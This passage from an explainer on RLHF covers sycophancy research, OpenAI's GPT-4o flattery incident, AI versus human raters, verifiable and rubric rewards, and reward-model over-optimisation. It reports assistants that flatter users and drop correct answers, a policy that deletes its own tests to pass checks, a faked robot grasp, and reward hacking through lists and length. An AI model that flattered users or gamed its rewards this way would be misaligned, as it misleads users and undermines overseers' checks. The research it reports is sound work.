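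Developers of chat assistants soon adopted both the method and the split between helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a model to judge harmlessness. By 2025 OpenAI had moved from a single reward to several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first fine-tuned ChatGPT's models on good answers written by people or existing models. The company then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on several signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its published rules, and whether users liked them.

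### Flattery

Raters judging replies to open questions may favour those that agree with the user. A policy can then raise its reward by flattering users or repeating their mistakes, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often dropped a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

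To see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness data that Bai's group had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views, and used a statistical model to predict raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

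Even a small preference for agreement can matter because training amplifies it. Suppose agreeing with the user raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the starting policy agrees half the time. If β is 0.1 and the replies are otherwise equally good, the best policy would agree 92% of the time.

The researchers also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. As with the convincing wrong answers in the previous section, they could not penalise errors they didn't notice. The raters had no internet access,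 and the researchers had picked each flattering reply from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness, so ordinary flattery should fool people less often.

Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of flattery and reduced others, depending on the method. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a false attribution. During reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased praise and repeated false attributions more often. It showed some flattery before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences at that stage cannot be the only cause.

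### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

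The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured flattery. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

That response was weak evidence, because thumbs-up ratings were among the measures in the user test. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery will look better on that measure. Unlike eBay's star ratings, which were mostly noise, the thumbs data contained a consistent bias that training could exploit.

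In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually regret following flattering advice, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before each release, and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

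### Later measurements and remedies

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why earlier studies disagreed about where flattery begins. Most had counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how sure the model was beforehand. The researchers separated the two using the probabilities that a model gives to its own answer and to the one the user suggests:

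lead = log(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, for a lead of 2.1. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, so the lead is 0.2 and the push is 1.9, but the model's answer stays the same. The same push would change the answer of a less certain model that started at 60% and 30%, because its lead would be only 0.7.

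The researchers applied this to 13 versions of five open model families, taken from stages between general training and final release. Models already deferred to claims in the prompt before any training on human feedback, and gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. But they rarely abandoned an answer just because a user objected. After further training, every version gave in more often than the model it came from. When the user's objection named another answer, most gave up answers they had been sure of about as readily as ones they had been unsure of. All the questions were multiple-choice and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger assistants.

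Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked again at raters. They point out that agreement is often right, since a user may have made a valid claim. They had a model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table shows how the reply that raters preferred compared with its rival:

| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
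| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where agreement was justified, but there were worrying exceptions when users made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a situation with another person. In those cases, the more agreeable reply led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. The people in Community Alignment were more diverse, but they also had a different task and saw different conversations, so their diversity may not explain the difference.

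These results favour correcting the data over penalising agreement, because the penalty would also apply when a model confirms something true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and making sure the data contain enough claims that need correcting. A reward model can also do better without new judgements. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model picked fewer flattering replies.

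*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes limiting the policy. It derives the policy closest to the usual RLHF optimum that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. This could prevent models from giving in to objections, which mostly arises after general training, but it would not remove the deference that Yao and colleagues found in models before any such training.

### Whose preferences the model learns

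A few dozen people can influence an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. About 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's early feedback data. Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters answered a demographic survey. Of these respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was over 64.

The preferences of researchers and customers count as well as those of raters. Ouyang and colleagues note that they wrote the raters' instructions themselves and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers sent the prompts that determined what the model practised on. The first customers on the waiting list were OpenAI employees, so early customers came disproportionately from the company's own networks.

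InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues gave their raters more freedom, and those raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time. Most of OpenAI's comparisons had a single rater, so OpenAI could not tell from the data which requests people disagreed about. Only about 8% of prompts for the reward model asked for an opinion and 1% for a moral judgement, but people can also disagree about how long, cautious or friendly an ordinary reply should be.

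One response is to recruit a wider range of people, as Community Alignment did. This makes the data more representative, but a single reward model still merges everyone's judgements into one ranking. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the members of a minority group when a text mainly affects them, but somebody then has to decide which groups get more weight and when.

Developers can learn a separate reward for each group or person, although few users give enough feedback for this. They can also let users choose how the model behaves. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it would offer several default personalities, arguing that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users from every culture.

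The case against a shared standard is strongest for matters of taste. If one person wants brief answers and another wants detailed ones, there is no reason to give both a medium-length answer, or whichever length most raters liked. A shared standard also gives a lot of power to the company that writes it, and users who disagree with it may have little say.

But facts don't vary from user to user, and someone with a false belief may well prefer a model that shares it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages from fictional users, with and without a profile of the user. Adding the profile just before the message increased unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different fictional user also increased it, while long analytical texts slightly reduced it, so the extra length doesn't explain the increase. These experiments changed only the model's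 input. A personal reward model could have a larger effect because it would train the policy directly on the user's approval.

A shared standard also protects people outside the conversation. A user who wants help harassing a colleague may be happy with a model that provides it, but the colleague can't rate the response. And outsiders can test one published standard much more easily than millions of personal ones.

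The best compromise is probably to let users choose the style of replies while keeping one standard for truth and for harm to others. Style is not always easy to separate from substance. Someone who asks for an encouraging assistant has made a reasonable choice about tone, but if they plan to put all their savings into a bad business, encouragement becomes bad advice.

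## Choosing between human raters, AI raters and automatic checks

A program can check whether a calculation is correct or whether code passes its tests, so developers don't need people for either. An AI rater, usually a language model, can judge things such a program can't check, such as whether a refusal explains its reasons. This works if someone can write the standard down and the model applies it reliably. People are the best judges when the standard itself is undecided, such as how cautious an assistant should be about medical advice.

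A single request can call for automatic checks, AI raters and human raters. Suppose a user wants a household budget and a note explaining it to their partner. A program can check that the figures add up, and an AI rater can check that the note mentions every cut. The developer would have to ask people whether the note should be blunt or tactful.

### From a written principle to a preference label

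AI feedback usually replaces only the human comparisons in the procedure. *Constitutional AI* introduced the method in 2022. Anthropic wanted a harmless assistant that explained its objections instead of evading the question, and used no human judgements of harm to train it.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise its own reply according to a written principle and then to rewrite the reply. After four rounds of this, they fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten replies, together with ordinary helpful answers. They then collected comparisons as follows:

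1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies, A and B, to a harmful request.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. A feedback model reads the conversation, the principle and both replies, followed by the words "The answer is:".
4. The program takes the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as the next word, and scales them to add up to 1.

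If the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.18, the label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The reward model's loss is then

loss = −0.7 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.3 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is smallest when the gap between the scores is 0.85. A plain vote for A would keep pushing the gap wider, and the researchers got much better results with probabilities than with votes. When they had the feedback model reason before answering, it was nearly always certain of its choice. They therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.41. Without this limit the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

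Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But these workers had been told to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive one, while the people who supplied the older harmlessness data had not. The result therefore partly reflects a better standard, which an AI rater could apply without new human comparisons.

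Too much training made the assistant preachy. It scolded users, or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Revising 16 sentences is easier than revising 100,000 human choices, although reading the sentences isn't enough to know how the feedback model will interpret them.

### AI feedback against human feedback

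*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. They took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The AI rater saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its answers. People then evaluated the policies:

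| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's early data, which favoured evasive answers, so AI raters might have a smaller advantage over better human labels.

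The AI rater agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues considered this good, because human agreement on the same dataset was 73–77%. But they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was very confident, and these should be easier to judge.

Agreement with human choices also poorly predicted which policy people would prefer. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices 74% of the time and the one trained on human labels 79%, yet people liked the policies trained with them equally. A simpler prompt for the AI rater raised the reward model's accuracy to 78%, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the 74% model in 59% of comparisons.

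Smaller AI raters were less reliable. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people only 63% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Still, a policy of the same size trained on its labels beat the supervised model 68% of the time. The researchers also had this small model score each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. A policy trained this way won 74% of the time, perhaps because the AI rater was scoring the policy's current output instead of examples from before training.

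Summaries are easier to judge than mathematical answers, because a rater can read a summary beside the original post but may have to solve the problem to judge an answer. In *HRLAIF* (2024), basic AI labels for mathematics were right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Labelling in several stages raised this to 80%.

### How far AI raters agree with people now

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on 400 comparisons with known human preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, had the highest agreement with those preferences, at 71%. Soumik had it score each reply on five criteria, explain its reasoning, and repeat the judgement with the replies in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. The same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 69.5%.

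The largest bias was towards formatting. Soumik showed the models pairs of replies with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which marks headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four models chose it 73–97% of the time. A policy trained on their judgements would probably learn to use bullet points whether or not readers wanted them.

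Llama and both Gemini models preferred padded replies, GPT-4o was neutral on length, and Claude slightly preferred shorter replies. A panel of models from different companies might therefore cancel out some of the length bias, but it would reduce formatting bias less because most of the models share it.

Soumik found almost no bias towards whichever reply came first, but the test used two identical replies and allowed ties, so the right answer was easy to see. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine models tended to answer "A" regardless of content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some models that judge images are still sensitive to order, are even more sensitive to length, and tend to favour their own outputs.

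According to *PromptOps* (2026), choosing a more capable model doesn't remove these biases by itself. A more capable model can still agree better with human raters. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.40 with the majority of human raters. GPT-5.4 was too generous, and adding one sentence asking it to be conservative raised kappa to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Human experts had a kappa of only 0.72 with one another, so 1 was not a realistic target. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI rater agreed with three volunteers about as well as they agreed with each other.

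Lambert describes human data as noisier but less biased than AI data. Collecting more data averages out careless mistakes, but not an AI rater's bias towards bullet points. But human raters also share biases, favouring longer answers and answers that agree with them.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward avoids these biases because a program computes it without a rater's opinion. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests.

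After DeepSeek published its R1 models in January 2025, this became a standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, with GRPO and simple checks of the answer and its format, without example solutions or a learned reward model. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

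Automatic checks can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form or accept a wrong program that passes weak tests. Suppose a check rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, at random. Correct answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours correct answers, though the difference is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect check would give. This may be one reason why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The argument fails if the policy can control the errors. For example, if a check accepts any program that deletes its own tests, the policy can learn to delete them every time.

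Some early results are also hard to interpret. Lambert reports that training on random rewards improved benchmark scores for some models, probably because they had already seen similar problems. Researchers need a random-reward control, like the shuffled star ratings on eBay, to know whether the reward itself helped.

Checking the final answer does not measure whether the explanation is clear, and most requests to a chat assistant have no known answer to check against.

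### Scoring against a rubric

Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended tasks by dividing a judgement into smaller ones. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has five hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and five looser principles, such as using engaging language. An AI rater checks each one, and a program combines the results:

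reward = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose each hard rule has a weight of 3 and each principle a weight of 1, for a total of 20. A reply that breaks one hard rule by naming only four artefacts, but meets every other criterion, scores 17/20, or 0.85. A reply that follows every hard rule but ignores four principles scores 0.80. To make the rules truly hard, the developer has to set the reward to zero when a reply breaks one.

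Developers usually need a separate rubric for each prompt, and a language model often writes it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people were little better than chance at predicting which research report readers would prefer. A rubric can therefore be clear and easy to apply but still measure the wrong things. Rubrics written for the specific question did much better, especially when the model writing them was trained on human preferences.

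*C2* (2026) also learns to write rubrics from ordinary comparisons, which saves paying people to write them. It trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to judge replies with them. On one benchmark, it was 6.5 points better at predicting preferences than reward models that reason without rubrics. Policies trained with it had a win rate 6 points higher on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. AlpacaEval's judge is itself a language model, so the higher win rate may partly reflect preferences that AI raters share.

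### Vision-language models as raters for robots

An AI rater judging a robot's behaviour has to work from images. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini a description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of two clips. Gemini described and compared the clips, and a second prompt turned its analysis into a preference or a tie. The researchers then trained the policy directly on these preferences, much as DPO does for text.

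Gemini's labels were about 70% accurate on three simulated tasks and 81% on the fourth. With 10,000 comparisons per task, policies trained on them succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% for policies trained on correct labels and 52% for policies that imitated the recordings. Discarding ties improved the results.

When two clips are equally bad, a model asked to compare them may give a false reason for preferring one. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the same group therefore had Gemini rate one clip at a time, on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Early in training, nearly all the ratings were low, and the reward model learned to give every clip the same rating. The researchers fixed this by including every rating level in each batch and giving rare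 levels more weight. They also used a loss with an upper limit, which reduced the effect of any one mistaken rating.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) trains a robot's policy on the sum of two rewards. For the first, a language model writes several versions of code that calculates a reward from measurements such as the position of a nail, and the system keeps the version that best matches a vision-language model's preferences between videos. Choosing the version with the highest task success had sometimes produced a robot that hit the nail with the hammer's handle. A neural network trained on the same preferences provides the second reward, and it can pick up qualities that the code leaves out.

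The vision-language model preferred the video with more progress in 51.5% of pairs and the wrong one in 15%, and gave no preference in the rest. When it did choose, it was therefore right 77% of the time. The table shows average success on seven simulated tasks, using 500 labels per task:

| Reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Code only | 83% |
| Learned from preferences only | 59% |
| Both | 99% |
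| Benchmark's own detailed reward | 99% |

Model fees for training averaged $0.37 per task. Ni and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, which used the hammer successfully in 80% of 20 attempts, compared with 35% for the best alternative.

They made the simulated arm invisible in the images used to train the learned reward. This rules out tricks like the fake grasp in OpenAI's experiment, but it can't be done with a real arm.

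### What 10,000 comparisons cost

According to Lambert, a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label costs less than one cent. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 comparisons and pays $5 for each human judgement and $0.01 for each AI label. To audit the AI labels, two people independently judge the same 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

In the audit, the two people agree with each other 75% of the time and the AI rater agrees with them 73% of the time, which is close enough. But on the 100 medical questions in the sample, the figures are 80% and 60%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the developer has people judge the other 900 medical questions in the dataset.

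| Cost | People only | AI with an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 labels | $50,000 | $100 |
| Audit, 2,000 human judgements | – | $10,000 |
| 900 more medical questions | – | $4,500 |
| Total | $50,000 | $14,600 |

Almost all of the cheaper option's cost is still human work. The totals would be $6,700 and about $2,500 using Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimates of $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per AI label. Neither total includes writing the standard or training the raters. The developer would also need a new audit whenever the policy's outputs changed substantially.

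The audit can also help correct the labels. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 proof that combining many biased AI labels with a few human ones can recover human preferences under certain conditions. In practice, combining the two does not always help. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human ones, the policy did no better than with the human labels alone.

### What people still judge

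Companies still use human preference data but publish little about how much they collect. Lambert writes that many in the industry see this data as a major technical advantage, and that no study has established the right balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Some research suggests sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later.

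According to Lambert, NVIDIA combines human preferences collected by Scale AI with feedback from language models for its Nemotron models. Google's TranslateGemma used human judgement less directly, through metrics trained on professional translators' ratings.

Anthropic still uses constitutional AI, and in January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them. It has used a similar method to shape Claude's personality since 2024. Researchers choose a trait, such as curiosity, and the model generates relevant questions, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. Human raters supply none of this data, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

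## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

A policy usually trains against a reward model that imperfectly imitates the judgements of people or AI raters. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor training target, because the policy moves towards the outputs that the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the rarest output has that feature:

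| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

If a developer drew pairs of different outputs from the starting policy, the reward model would rank 92% of them correctly. But the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | Average score | Average quality |
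| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation mostly replaces worse outputs with better ones, while heavy optimisation replaces both with outputs that score higher but are much lower in quality.

### Three sources of error

A reward model trained on too little data makes random errors even on ordinary outputs. As with translation metrics, part of any rise in score is then only error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, the share that reflects real quality is

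variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This share is always positive, so random error of this kind cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

Over-optimisation can occur when the policy produces outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison used to train the reward model, because no answer was longer than a page. The reward model may learn that length is always good, and the policy may then write ten pages. More comparisons of one-page answers would do little to correct this.

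Raters can also be mistaken, and then even a perfect model of their judgements rewards the wrong thing. This is why a robot learned to fake a grasp and why chatbots learn to flatter. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy earned its reward by passing two easy tests. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with that reward and 0.63 with one another's verdicts, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The reward was therefore a good model of the raters but a worse guide to correctness.

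### Gao's laws

Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation precisely, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the output that the gold model scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a policy against each reward model, and measured the results with the gold model.

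The gold score rose and then fell, as people's preferences had in the summarisation experiments. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose score is set to 0, the curves fit

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted number, not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to unfamiliar outputs. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n law using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

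For example, for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and returns to 0 at d = 10. But d = 5 means a KL divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n would never reach this peak in practice. With a worse reward model (β = 0.25), the peak would come at d = 2, after only about 150 samples.

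For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.3, d is about 10 and the KL divergence is about 106 nats. As with Reddit summaries, reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

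Methods without a separate reward model are also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's law for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished outputs.

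Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, and a policy cannot use them to find anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N outputs is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so the developer should allow about 25% more KL divergence and can expect about 12% more improvement.

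The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. Neither study measures the harm from raters' mistakes, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### Stopping sooner and asking again

The remedies differ in which errors they address:

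| Remedy | Too little data | Unfamiliar outputs | Mistaken raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More comparisons of the same kind | Corrects | Helps a little | No effect |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Comparisons of the policy's new outputs | Corrects | Corrects | No effect |
| Ensemble of reward models | Reduces | Reduces if the models disagree | No effect |
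| Independent constraint | Blocks known faults | Blocks known faults | Blocks known faults |
| More time or evidence for raters | Helps a little | No effect | Corrects |

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the small reward model's score was higher with it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. With early stopping, a developer can save versions of the policy during one run and choose among them later, whereas testing each new penalty requires another run. But somebody has to judge the saved versions, because the last one will usually have the highest reward model score.

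Neither remedy corrects the reward model, and both can also prevent real improvement. Fresh comparisons show the reward model what the policy has started to do, which is how continuous feedback prevented the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

β × d × log k

to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a score of 3.1, two give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 2.1 points, so the benefit per round shrinks. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

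Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at large distances, but the gains from further rounds had largely faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained.

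The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because their outputs had become less varied. A developer who starts each round from the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for mathematics, should check that it is not already over-optimised.

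### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that only one of them rates highly may be overrated. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

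Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. The second answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, because of one model's score of 7. Comparing the lowest scores favours the first answer, by 1.9 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours it, by about 2.0 to −0.7.

The researchers used a gold model to make the comparisons and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of its answers to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final quality was about 30% higher than a single reward model's when no answers were reversed, and about 75% higher when some were. With reversed answers, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not.

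With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, although four did almost as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which one reward model has three final layers that each give a score. It limited over-optimisation about as well as three separate models.

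Coste's simulated errors were random, so different reward models could respond to them differently. Real preference data also contain patterns that every model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and found that ensembles helped but left several kinds of reward hacking in place:

- Chatbot answers in list form rose from about 8% of the training data to about 50% of the policy's outputs.
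- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of models can reduce it below 1. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either if all five scores are too high. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree about close calls, but far from the training data their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

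Reward models in an ensemble share fewer errors when they are more varied. The researchers compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. They used a larger reward model to measure how often best-of-n summaries beat those of the supervised model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with the separately pretrained ensembles. Separate pretraining is very expensive, and even these ensembles still rewarded lists and longer summaries.

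### Independent constraints

A constraint limits something other than the reward, such as length or the share of answers written as lists. It differs from a fixed penalty, which a policy can outweigh with a large enough reward. *IR³* (2026) estimates how much of an output's reward comes from features the policy is exploiting, and sets a ceiling on the average. A penalty gets stronger while the average is above the ceiling and weaker once it falls back below.

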